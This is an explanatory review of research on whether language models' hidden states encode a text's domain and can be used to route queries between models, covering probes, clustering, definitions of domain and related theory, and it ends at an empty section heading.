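# Can a language model's hidden states identify the domain of a text and route it without a task prompt?

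## Hidden states, prompts and routing: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. While processing the text, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which differ between a medical question, a contract clause and a geometry problem. Researchers have tried to use these differences to sort texts by subject without instructing the model to do so, and to decide which of several models should answer a query. Success at both tasks would not show whether the model itself uses the differences when it produces an answer.

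### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which operate on tokens rather than words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. A typical tokenizer would turn the question "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" into about fourteen tokens, with "ibuprofen" probably split into two or three.

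The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received, and engineers call the running total at each position the "residual stream". A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), for example, takes its hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, where each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. At that layer, the hidden states for the ibuprofen question would contain about 50,000 numbers in total. Usually no single number represents "medicine"; any information about the subject is in the pattern across many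 numbers.

All this happens during the prefill, the model's pass over the input before it writes anything. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) defines the prefill as the stage that ends when the model produces its first new token. The prefill processes all input tokens in parallel. Generation is slower because it produces one token at a time.

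A model must run the prefill before it can answer, so obtaining its hidden states takes almost no extra computation if the same model then replies. *IntroLM* (2026) uses this in a system with one small and one large model. The small model runs its prefill and produces a score for how likely it is to answer correctly. If the score is high enough, it generates the answer from the stored results of that pass. If a different model answers, the prefill is extra computation, though the amount can be small. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.76% of the total cost for a pool of eleven large models.

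In most generative models, the attention step at any position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The hidden state at "What" is therefore the same whether the question goes on to ask about ibuprofen or about a speed limit. The states at "ibuprofen" can reflect the drug but not the later word "adult". Only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, so Varshney and colleagues treat its hidden state as an upper bound on what any single position can hold about the prompt. However, nothing in the architecture guarantees that this state keeps the information a researcher wants.

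The last token is also often not part of the question. In the maths examples that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues print, one multiple-choice template ends in "Answer:" and another template ends in "A:", so the vector they extract comes from the template's closing characters. By contrast, in encoder models such as DeBERTa, which they use for comparison, attention runs in both directions, so every token can draw on the full text.

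### One vector for a whole text

A classifier normally wants one vector per text, and the prefill supplies one per token. Pooling closes the gap. For a text of T tokens with hidden states h₁, h₂, … h_T at some layer, the two usual choices are

- the average, (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T
- the last state, h_T.

Averaging the hidden states weights every token equally, including function words and formatting. Using only the last token's state depends on the model having collected the relevant information there.

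A classifier's accuracy can depend on whether it uses activations averaged over a text's tokens or only those of the last token. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) trained small classifiers to tell mathematics, code and general text apart, using activations from the last block of several models. These activations are the outputs of weight matrices applied to hidden states, rather than the hidden states themselves. The mathematics in the training data came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems, and part of the test came from another collection, MATH500. With Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, the classifier on averaged activations recognised 64% of the MATH500 problems as mathematics, and the classifier on the last token's activations recognised 99%. With Qwen3-8B, the two scored 77% and 81%, a difference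 smaller than the spread between training runs.

Texts that mix subjects are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues interleaved mathematics and code in known proportions and compared each classifier's predicted probability of "mathematics" with the true share, on Qwen3-1.7B. They describe the last-token classifier as the most sensitive to which subject comes first, as one would expect of a vector taken from the end of the text. Their error figures don't clearly support this. When mathematics came first instead of code, the last-token error rose from 0.24 to 0.27, while the error of the averaged version changed more, falling from 0.25 to 0.18.

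### Three ways to get a label

Suppose someone wants to classify the ibuprofen question by subject, or more generally by domain. For now, a domain is a label such as "medicine" or "law"; what counts as one is a separate problem.

The obvious way to identify a text's domain is to put a task prompt before it, such as "Say which of these subjects the following text belongs to: medicine, law, mathematics", and have the model write the answer. This needs no preparation, and the list of subjects can change with each query. But the model has to generate text, someone has to parse it, and small models may fail at the task. When Chen and colleagues tried this, they had to describe the classes in the prompt to get reasonable accuracy, and the Llama-3.2-1B models did not return valid answers.

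The second way leaves the question unchanged and trains a probe. A researcher collects questions whose subject is known, runs each through the model, saves one pooled vector per question, and fits a small classifier to the vectors while the model stays frozen. The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which has one weight vector w and one constant b for each label. It computes the score w·h + b for a new vector h and returns the label with the highest score. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and trained it on 4,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with four labels: mathematics, biomedical, law and humanities. Given the last-token states from the prefill of the ibuprofen question, the classifier would ideally return "biomedical". It would also assign one of the four labels to a question about bicycle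 repair, because this kind of probe can only return labels it was trained on.

Chen and colleagues also test a lighter variant, which they call "training-free". It stores the average and variance of the activations for each class and assigns a new text to the class with the closest statistics. It uses no gradient training, but it computes the class statistics from labelled texts, a step that Chen and colleagues call the equivalent of training.

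Clustering doesn't need labels. An algorithm groups the vectors from, say, ten thousand unsorted questions by closeness. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts from k centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until little changes. The ibuprofen question might land in cluster 7, but somebody still has to look at that cluster's members to see what they share. Most may be medical, or they may have something else in common, such as being short English questions with numerical answers. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* reports that the developers of Funnel Pooling, a learned way of combining hidden states, observed this problem on multilingual queries, where standard pooling can produce clusters that follow language and format more than topic.

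### Routing

In much of this literature, the purpose of labelling a text is to route it. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) defines routing as selecting, from a pool of candidate models, the one that should answer a query. The router selects a model before any of them has answered.

One way to do this is with domain labels. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues started from a lookup table that assigned mathematics to a version of Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedical questions to a medical version, and law and humanities to the original model. The ibuprofen question would go to the medical version. Varshney and colleagues instead skip the subject and estimate how likely each model is to answer the question correctly.

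Routing is already in commercial use, for example in the "model router" that Microsoft offers in its Foundry service. According to the product documentation, the router analyses the whole request, including the conversation history and any tool definitions. It estimates which model in the pool would give the best result, takes into account the customer's preference for cost or quality, and forwards the prompt. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples and stresses that it is "not an LLM itself". The documentation does not indicate that it uses a language model's hidden states, so the product shows only that there is demand for routing.

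Routers based on hidden states are at an earlier stage. In its open-source routing library, NeMo Switchyard, NVIDIA describes both an "LLM classifier", where a language model judges the request, and a "prefill router", where a small network works on the residual stream. The developer Morishige found that version 0.2.0 of the library still lacked the prefill router (*I looked into how the prefill router in NVIDIA NeMo Switchyard works*).

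### What "implicit" can mean

Reading a subject or a routing decision off hidden states sounds like something the model does by itself, and "implicit" is a natural word for it. The word covers at least three different things:

- **No instruction.** The input does not ask the model to name the domain or choose a model.
- **No labelled examples.** Nobody has to supply texts with known subjects, or queries with known results, beforehand.
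- **No separate classifier.** Nothing outside the model turns the activations into a decision.

Asking the model directly fails the first of these conditions but meets the other two, provided the prompt contains no worked examples. Probes meet the first but fail the other two.

| Method | No instruction | No labelled examples | No separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without examples | no | yes | yes |
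| Trained probe (Hipolito Garcia and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Stored class statistics (Chen and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Router trained on correctness (Varshney and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Clustering | yes | yes, until someone names the clusters | no |

Most published methods that work on hidden states are like the three middle rows in that they are implicit only in the first sense. Even this needs qualifying, because many of the inputs in Hipolito Garcia and colleagues' experiments do carry an instruction, such as "Answer the following question", though not one about domains. The templates also differ between datasets, so the wording around a question can reveal which dataset it came from.

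Labels also don't have to be subject names. *Federate the Router* (2026) describes a family of routers that train no dedicated network. They choose a model based on where a query falls among earlier queries and how the models performed on those nearby. This doesn't require labeling a cluster of queries as medical, but someone must have scored the models' answers to the queries in that cluster.

The third sense rules out some systems that look implicit to the user. One is the Semantic Router from vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models. According to a vLLM release note, the router initially sorted queries into 14 subject categories taken from MMLU. The user types no instruction, but ModernBERT, which vLLM (2025) describes as a lightweight, standalone classifier, does the sorting, so the router doesn't use the hidden states of the model that answers. To pass all three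 tests, a mechanism would have to be inside the model. The nearest candidate is the mixture of experts, a model that has several parallel blocks in its layers and selects a few of them for each token.

### Four claims

These distinctions separate four claims about whether hidden states can identify a domain and route a text. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

1. *Domain information is present in the hidden states.* The vectors for medical questions differ systematically from those for legal ones. The difference may be faint, tangled up with other properties of the text, or recoverable only with a great deal of labelled data.
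2. *A simple method can read it.* A linear probe, a comparison with class averages or a clustering algorithm gets the subject right, including on texts from sources that played no part in setting the method up. The ibuprofen question should come out as medical even if every medical text in the training data was a multiple-choice exam item.
3. *Reading it helps to choose a model.* Sending the ibuprofen question where its domain points gives better or cheaper answers than always using the best single model, and beats what a router could do with the text alone. A perfect domain classifier could fail here, if the medical model happens to be no better at dosage questions than the general one.
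4. *The model itself uses it.* The information a probe finds takes part in producing the answer. Accuracy figures cannot establish this, however high they are; it takes a causal test, in which a researcher changes or removes that part of the hidden state and measures what happens to the output. Varshney and colleagues make the point about their own probes, which they say measure "predictive association, not the effect of intervening".

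The fourth claim implies the first, but later claims do not always imply earlier ones. A model could depend on domain information that no simple probe recovers, or that is useless for routing. It could also carry information that a probe recovers easily but that never affects its answer.

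## What a domain is, and why a model would represent it

Before claiming that hidden states differ between medical and legal questions, a researcher must sort the questions into those two groups. There are several ways to do this, and they classify many texts differently. "Domain" may therefore mean a text's subject in one paper and the source of its file in another.

### Competing definitions

The usual definition of a domain comes from machine translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) treats a domain as a corpus from one source, so two domains may differ in topic, genre, style, formality or several of these at once. Its corpora were film subtitles, medical documents, legislation, translations of the Koran and texts about software. A system trained on the software texts translated a subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Switches to paused".

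This definition is attractive because the label comes with the file, so nobody has to judge which domain a text belongs to. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) defends it by arguing that adapting a translation system depends more on vocabulary, phrasing and style than on subject. It also calls topic labels subjective, since "medical" datasets range from clinical reports to public health texts.

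Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, make almost the same observation about the word "medical" but reach the opposite conclusion. They object that a single source can contain many kinds of text and that different sources can contain similar sentences. Defining domains by source also becomes unwieldy on the web. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer.

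The alternatives describe the text itself. Topic is what the text is about. *Defining Boundaries* (2024) summarises a scheme by van der Wees and colleagues, who define a domain by its provenance, topic and genre, where genre covers function, register, syntax and style. The linguist Plank argues that topic and genre leave out other properties, such as sentence type and language. Language matters because, for a multilingual model, whether a text is in German affects the next word more than whether it is medical. Work on routing adds task type. The classes that Chen and colleagues used (mathematics, code and general text) are at least partly kinds of task.

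Topic is not a full substitute for source. *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019) points out that two sources can differ in how much they cover each topic and in the words they use within one topic. For example, two collections of travel writing share a topic, but one might mention Everest far more often and the other Yosemite.

Aharoni and Goldberg propose defining a domain as a group of sentences whose vectors in a pretrained language model lie close together. This definition suits an engineer who has a few hundred sentences and wants more like them, but it is circular when the question is whether hidden states can identify a domain. If domains are clusters of hidden states, no experiment could show that hidden states fail to separate them. In practice, Aharoni and Goldberg avoid this circularity by scoring their clusters against the source labels that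 they criticise.

### Topic and format on the web

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a tool that gives every web page two labels, a topic and a format. The topic is the page's subject matter, such as Health or Politics. The format is its style, intent and venue, such as Tutorial or Academic Writing. There are 24 topics and 24 formats.

The team drafted the categories by hand, had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (an open model with 405 billion parameters) label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing the results. They then trained two classifiers of 140 million parameters each to reproduce the large model's labels and used them to label 200 billion tokens of web text. Some boundaries were chosen for convenience. Mathematics is part of Science & Technology, cooking recipes count as tutorials, and comment sections share a label with discussion forums because the labelling models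 gave uncertain predictions when the two were separate. Wettig and colleagues stress that there are many valid ways to divide the web and that theirs is no "ground truth".

With both labels on every page, they could measure how far one predicts the other. Their measure is normalised mutual information,

NMI(T; F) = 2 · I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F)),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a random page's topic, H(F) is the same for its format, and I(T; F) is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The value is 0 if the labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For WebOrganizer it is about 0.10. A few pairs do go together, such as software development and documentation, but in general, knowing that a page is a tutorial reveals little about its subject. A paper that reports results on "domains" without saying which kind could be measuring either of two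 nearly unrelated properties.

Wettig and colleagues also divided the same corpus into 24 clusters with k-means. The clusters matched topic fairly well (0.46) and format poorly (0.13), and using 576 clusters hardly changed these figures. On this evidence, domains defined by clustering are roughly topics. But the vectors came from an encoder built to place texts of similar meaning close together. A generative model's hidden states may group texts differently, and the multilingual queries suggest that they sometimes do, because standard pooling on those queries reflected language and format.

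But format also matters. When the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixes of data, rebalancing the topics raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.7%, and rebalancing the formats raised it to 53.4%. Doing both raised it to 54.6%, as expected if the two labels capture different things.

### Hard cases

The definitions classify some texts differently. The first two texts in the table are from Aharoni and Goldberg's corpus, and the others are made up for illustration.

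| Text | Corpus of origin | Topic | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Viruses and virus-like organisms" | EU legislation | biology or medicine | item in a legal list |
| A line about referring a man to the International Criminal Court | film subtitles | law | spoken dialogue |
| A word problem about sharing out apples | school exercises | mathematics | short story with a question |
| A proof about groups of prime order | algebra textbook | mathematics | formal proof |
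| "May a doctor override a patient's refusal of a transfusion?" | ethics exam | medicine, ethics or law | exam question |

Aharoni and Goldberg clustered hidden states from BERT, a 2018 encoder with about 110 million parameters in the version used here. The clustering put the virus phrase with the medical documents and the court line with the legislation. Aharoni and Goldberg consider such assignments sensible, and they do match the topics of the texts. But the source label isn't wrong either, because someone translating the regulation would still need the phrasing of EU law. The clusters also don't always improve on the source labels. They put "Automatic Red-Eye Removal", a feature of photo software, with the medical documents.

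Some texts are too short to show a domain. The sentences that BERT's clusters misplaced averaged 11.6 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole corpus. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) goes further and argues that domain is not a property of individual sentences, since many are completely neutral. "Look around you" could come from a film, a sermon or the manual of a computer game. This matters for routing because the whole input may be one question as short as the one about ibuprofen.

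The word problem and the proof share a topic but little else. The word problem, about sharing out apples, uses the vocabulary of a kitchen or a shop and takes arithmetic to solve, whereas the proof needs definitions and a chain of deductions. WebOrganizer would put both under Science & Technology, but a router might do better to separate them if one of its models is good at arithmetic and weak at proofs. The difference between kinds of mathematics may also help explain why one of Chen and colleagues' classifiers, trained on word problems, did poorly on another collection.

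The medical ethics question fits three of the four labels in Hipolito Garcia and colleagues' experiment: biomedical, law and humanities. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per page for such cases. Aharoni and Goldberg chose a clustering method that scores how strongly each sentence belongs to every cluster, because a sentence can come from a mixture of domains.

Degrees of membership are easy to confuse with probabilities. If a classifier returns 0.5 for medicine and 0.5 for ethics, the text may belong to both domains, or it may belong to only one while the evidence doesn't settle which. Further text can resolve that uncertainty, but if the text belongs to both, it will only confirm the mixture.

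### The argument from next-token prediction

A language model starts out with none of these definitions. During pretraining, it receives long, usually unlabeled sequences of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that comes next. There is still reason to expect the model to form something like domains, because the best prediction of the next token depends on the kind of text.

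Take any set of domains that don't overlap and that together cover all texts. Probability theory then gives

p(next | text) = Σ p(domain | text) · p(next | domain, text),

where the sum runs over the domains. The factor p(domain | text) is the probability of a domain given the words so far. The factor p(next | domain, text) is the prediction one would make if the domain were certain.

Suppose there are only two domains, medical and legal, and they are equally common. The text contains the word "patient", which is ten times likelier in medical texts than in legal ones. The odds are now 10 to 1, so the probability of "medical" is 10/11, or 0.91. Next comes "plaintiff", which is fifty times likelier in legal texts. The odds become 10 to 50, and the probability of "medical" falls to 1/6, or 0.17. (This treats the words as independent once the domain is fixed, which real words are not.)

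The shift affects the prediction. Suppose the word "filed" would come next with probability 0.03 in a legal text and 0.0005 in a medical one. The sum gives it a probability of 0.025 with the updated weights, but only 0.003 with the old ones. Training lowers the error on such words, so it favours weights that track the domain.

The example also doesn't work well for hard cases. A report on a malpractice suit would contain both words, and 0.17 would be a poor measure of how medical it is.

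The formula holds for every way of dividing up texts, including useless ones such as whether the number of letters is odd or even, so it does not by itself prove that a model represents domains. For the argument to work, knowing the domain must improve the prediction beyond what the preceding words already provide. Often it won't. After "the United States of", for example, the next word is clear in almost any kind of text. A well-trained model must also make its predictions by estimating the domain, rather than by another method that gives the same results. Finally, the estimate must be readable from the hidden states.

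### Implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the same sum to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Given the input "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model infers a "concept" that the examples share, which plays the role of the domain. Here the concept is the pattern of short biographies, and the model continues the text to fit it.

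Their mathematical model of a document begins with a random draw of a concept. The concept then fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits tokens along the way. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has learned the resulting distribution perfectly. They then ask what happens to the weight of a wrong concept as the number of examples n grows. Relative to the right concept, this weight is multiplied by

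exp(n · r),

where r is the average logarithm, per example, of how much likelier the examples are under the wrong concept than under the right one. If r stays below zero, wrong concepts die out exponentially. At r = –0.5, ten examples would reduce a rival to 0.7% of its starting weight. The main obstacle is that a list of unrelated examples looks unnatural to a model trained on continuous documents. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes optimal anyway, provided that each example contains enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the odd jumps between examples.

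They tested this on an artificial dataset with five concepts, using transformers of 29 to 115 million parameters. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, and when the test prompts came from concepts missing from the training data. If the analogy with domains holds, a model can sort texts only into kinds that resemble something in its training data.

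But the theorem is about an ideal predictor, and the experiments measured outputs, so neither shows that the inference happens in the hidden states. Actual models also depart from the ideal. Word order makes no difference in the calculation with "patient" and "plaintiff", but in one of the artificial tests, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Later work is divided on the Bayesian account. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several results in its favour, including one that describes in-context learning as a form of topic modelling. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a 2024 study that argues against it, having found that large language models violate the martingale property. Bayesian learning requires this property when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, it means that a forecast should not drift on average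 as the forecaster adds data drawn from its own predictions. The evidence supports only the view that language models behave somewhat like Bayesian predictors in some settings.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside the network. They too used hidden Markov models to generate data, and they asked whether a transformer trained on the tokens represents the belief state. This is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process after reading the tokens so far. (These are states of the process that generates the data, not the hidden states of the transformer.) When a new token x arrives, the observer replaces the belief η with

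η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the process has two states, medical and legal, and never moves between them, this reduces to the calculation with "patient" and "plaintiff".

For a process with three states and three tokens, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the state. The theory predicts that the beliefs after all possible inputs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-number vectors at the end of the residual stream to the correct beliefs, and its outputs formed the predicted fractal. The fractal also appeared on inputs held out of the fit, and it collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. So this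 small transformer had learned to represent the probabilities in a form that a linear method can read, though nobody had shown it the states.

This is the best direct evidence for the step from prediction to representation, but it does not show that models represent domains. The processes had three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas the vocabularies of current models exceed 50,000 tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could only store a compressed version, and Shai and colleagues leave open what the compression would keep. Their processes also keep moving through all of their states, while a document's domain normally stays the same throughout. They expect the theory to extend to fixed properties, such as a user's identity, but they did not test this.

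Evidence from models trained on natural text is limited. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success on artificial tokens does not show that transformers track belief states in real language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. These shapes can arise without any belief state, for instance when several features cover different parts of one variable. Only one candidate was supported by both a prediction test and a causal test.

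### Supplying the source during training

If predicting text involves working out its source, then telling a model the source should change what it learns. Two studies from 2025 tried this.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's website address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. They trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. With 1.6 billion parameters, a model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. These results come from single runs, so small differences between variants may not be reliable.

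The wording of the label hardly mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. Short topics such as "technology leader biography", written by another language model, gave 56.6%. The labels therefore seem to help by marking which documents belong together, whether by source or by topic.

A separate test used common-sense questions with an address in front and no worked examples. The model trained with addresses answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This model's predictions therefore change with the domain it is given, as the factor p(next | domain, text) requires.

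The model trained with addresses was no better than the standard one at predicting the next token on held-out text without addresses, which is a difficulty for the argument. Gao and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They guess that the model learns to give more weight to useful sources or forms a better organised representation of the data.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, repeated the experiment on artificial texts whose true categories they knew. They generated the texts with grammars that expand symbols in five stages. Each stage had two alternative sets of rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and the grammar stood in for the domain. They trained 12-layer transformers, some with no labels and others with labels for one, three or all five stages in front of half the texts. Then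 they fitted linear probes to the hidden states to test whether the probes could identify the grammar when no label was present.

Training with labels made the grammar harder to identify from short inputs. From the first five tokens, the probes could identify the grammar in the model trained without labels, but they performed at about chance in the models trained with three or five labels. The gap largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens. The models trained with labels were also worse at continuing short inputs. Given five tokens, the model without labels continued them grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for three labels and 0% for five. Given 25 tokens, the figures were 82%, 88% and 83%.

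This supports the argument in one respect, because a model that never saw a label learned to infer the category from very little text, and supplying labels in training weakened that ability. But the average prediction loss was practically the same for all of these models, even at each text position that Higuchi and colleagues checked. Models can therefore predict the next token equally well while differing greatly in how much readable information they hold about the domain. Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which the models trained with labels are worse at guessing the category but better at using it, and the effects cancel out.

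Results on real text suggest the opposite. *Beyond URLs* (2025) trained probes to recognise authorship, topic and quality from an intermediate layer, and the model trained without metadata scored lowest on all three. Input length might explain the difference, since the disadvantage in the artificial experiment faded as the texts got longer, but neither study tests this.

### What the argument leaves open

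Even if every premise holds, the argument does not determine which categories a model forms. Training rewards any distinction that improves prediction, including topic, format, language, date and author, so the model's categories need not match a probe's four labels or WebOrganizer's 24. They could be much finer, perhaps down to single websites, since whole site names worked somewhat better than bare endings such as "org" in Gao and colleagues' ablations. They could also cut across human categories, for example by grouping exam questions from every subject together.

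The domain of a text also differs from the concepts in it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to a hidden variable's values from how it arranges those values. A model reading the word "viruses" in a regulation might represent the concept of disease strongly while assigning a high probability to the legal domain. A probe trained to detect "medicine" could respond to medical concepts or to the probability that the text is medical.

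It is equally uncertain which layer would represent the domain. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another process, with 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The linear readout failed at every individual layer and succeeded only when they joined the vectors from all layers. They explain that a distinction can disappear before the output if it doesn't affect the next token, even though it matters for later ones. The same could well happen to domain, because at many points in a text a doctor and a lawyer would continue with the same word. But in Higuchi and colleagues' models, the probes gave similar results at the four layers tested, from the first to the last.

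Finally, a model can track the domain without storing it in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the prediction task with the 36 belief states perfectly but does not represent those states linearly. Their experiments showed that the small trained networks they examined do represent belief states linearly, but separate experiments are needed to establish whether large models represent domains this way.

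## Evidence that hidden states separate domains

Since 2020, several groups have looked for domains in the hidden states of models trained on ordinary text. Some compared texts from different sources, while others compared scientific fields or exam subjects. They also differed in how they reduced each text to numbers. Much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from these choices.

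### Sentences from five sources

Aharoni and Goldberg published the first clear result in 2020. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of the five sources in Koehn and Knowles's corpus (subtitles, medicine, law, the Koran and software). They fed all 10,000 to several pretrained models without any instruction and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence's tokens.

To find groups among the vectors, they fitted a Gaussian mixture. This statistical model treats the vectors as draws from k bell-shaped clouds, and the fitting procedure adjusts the centre and spread of each cloud until the clouds together account for the data as well as they can. The procedure never uses the sources of the sentences. Aharoni and Goldberg brought those in only afterwards, to compute the purity of the clusters,

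purity = (1/N) · Σ_c max_d n(c, d),

where n(c, d) is the number of sentences from source d in cluster c, and N is the total number of sentences. Each cluster takes the label of its most common source, and purity is the share of sentences for which that label is right.

With five clusters, they obtained these figures:

| Vectors | Purity after PCA | Purity without PCA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66% | 85.74% |
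| GPT-2 | 70.30% | 37.82% |
| word2vec | 53.65% | 45.93% |
| Topic model (LDA) | 24.31% | – |

GPT-2 is a generative model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The older method word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. LDA sorts texts by words that tend to occur together. It learned only from the 10,000 sentences, while the other methods were pretrained, so its low score is weak evidence about how well topics separate domains.

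Aharoni and Goldberg give a purity of 15.08% for random assignment, which doesn't fit their definition. With five sources of equal size, the most common source in a cluster always supplies at least a fifth of it, so purity cannot fall below 20%. Compared with that 20% minimum, the topic model barely improved on chance, but BERT's result is still impressive.

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only a few of them. PCA made little difference to BERT but nearly doubled GPT-2's clustering purity, to 70%. Since PCA can only discard information, GPT-2's full hidden states must already have contained enough to reach that purity, and the clustering algorithm failed to find it. Poor clustering is therefore weak evidence that domain information is missing. Vector length alone can't explain the difference between the models, because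 BERT-base's vectors are as long as those of the smallest GPT-2, but it may have contributed, since long vectors give a mixture model too many quantities to estimate. Aharoni and Goldberg conclude only that the two kinds of model encode domain information very differently.

They also suggest that BERT did better because its attention runs in both directions. GPT-2's average includes the states of early tokens, which reflect only the first few words, and the same applies to current generative models.

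### What the clusters got wrong

Some of the misplaced sentences landed in the cluster that matched their topic rather than their source, as with the virus phrase in EU legislation. A subtitle about a "high priest of the boars" clustered with the Koran, and a safety warning in the software corpus about lung damage clustered with the medical documents.

Other errors had more to do with sentence form. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitle cluster included another 372, of which 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of the whole corpus. One was "What is Avonex?", a question from the medical documents about a drug. Film dialogue is full of short questions, so the sentence's form apparently affected BERT's clustering more than the drug's name did. The ibuprofen question could be misplaced in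 the same way.

The 88% is hard to interpret because the five sources differ in sentence length, vocabulary, formality and layout as well as topic, and a cluster can use any of these. Individual words alone separate the sources fairly well. With 15 clusters instead of five, word2vec reached 73% purity after PCA and BERT-base reached 88%. (Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, so only figures for the same number are comparable.) BERT's hidden states clearly hold more information than a list of words, but the experiment can't show how much of the extra information concerns subject matter.

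The distinction matters less for Aharoni and Goldberg's purpose, which was to pick training data for translation systems from a large mixed corpus. Given a small sample of the desired domain, their methods recovered more than 95% of the sentences from that source.

### Scientific abstracts

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) removed many of these differences by using only abstracts of scientific papers from computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics. The abstracts share a genre and have roughly the same structure, so topic should account for more of any separation than in the earlier experiment.

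The team ran the abstracts through eleven generative models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion), and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points. Except usually for computer science and electrical engineering, they found such a boundary for most pairs, especially in the later layers and in the larger models of each family.

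The existence of a boundary is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a flat boundary can generally separate vectors however they are labeled when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. Saglam and colleagues therefore dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. But even with twice as many vectors as dimensions, a boundary exists about half the time for random labels. For the 24-billion-parameter model, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, that is about 10,000 vectors, more than two fields close to the cut-off would supply. Larger models usually have hidden states with more dimensions, which makes a boundary easier to find regardless of what the models have learned about science.

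A second experiment shows that the number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the separation. Saglam and colleagues masked the rarer words in each abstract, starting with the rarest, and fitted the boundary again on the last layers of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10% masking. Other pairs remained highly separable until 50 to 60% masking, after which the texts could have belonged to any technical field. Masking doesn't change the number of abstracts or dimensions, so the loss of separation must come from the change in content. Because these pairs remained separable under so much masking, the result also suggests that the models don't rely on a handful of technical terms. Saglam and colleagues suggest that syntax and typical phrasing carry part of the information.

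The team made the task easier, though, by excluding every abstract that its authors had filed under more than one field. A router would have to handle such abstracts, which, like the medical ethics question, belong to more than one domain.

### Clusters with and without examples

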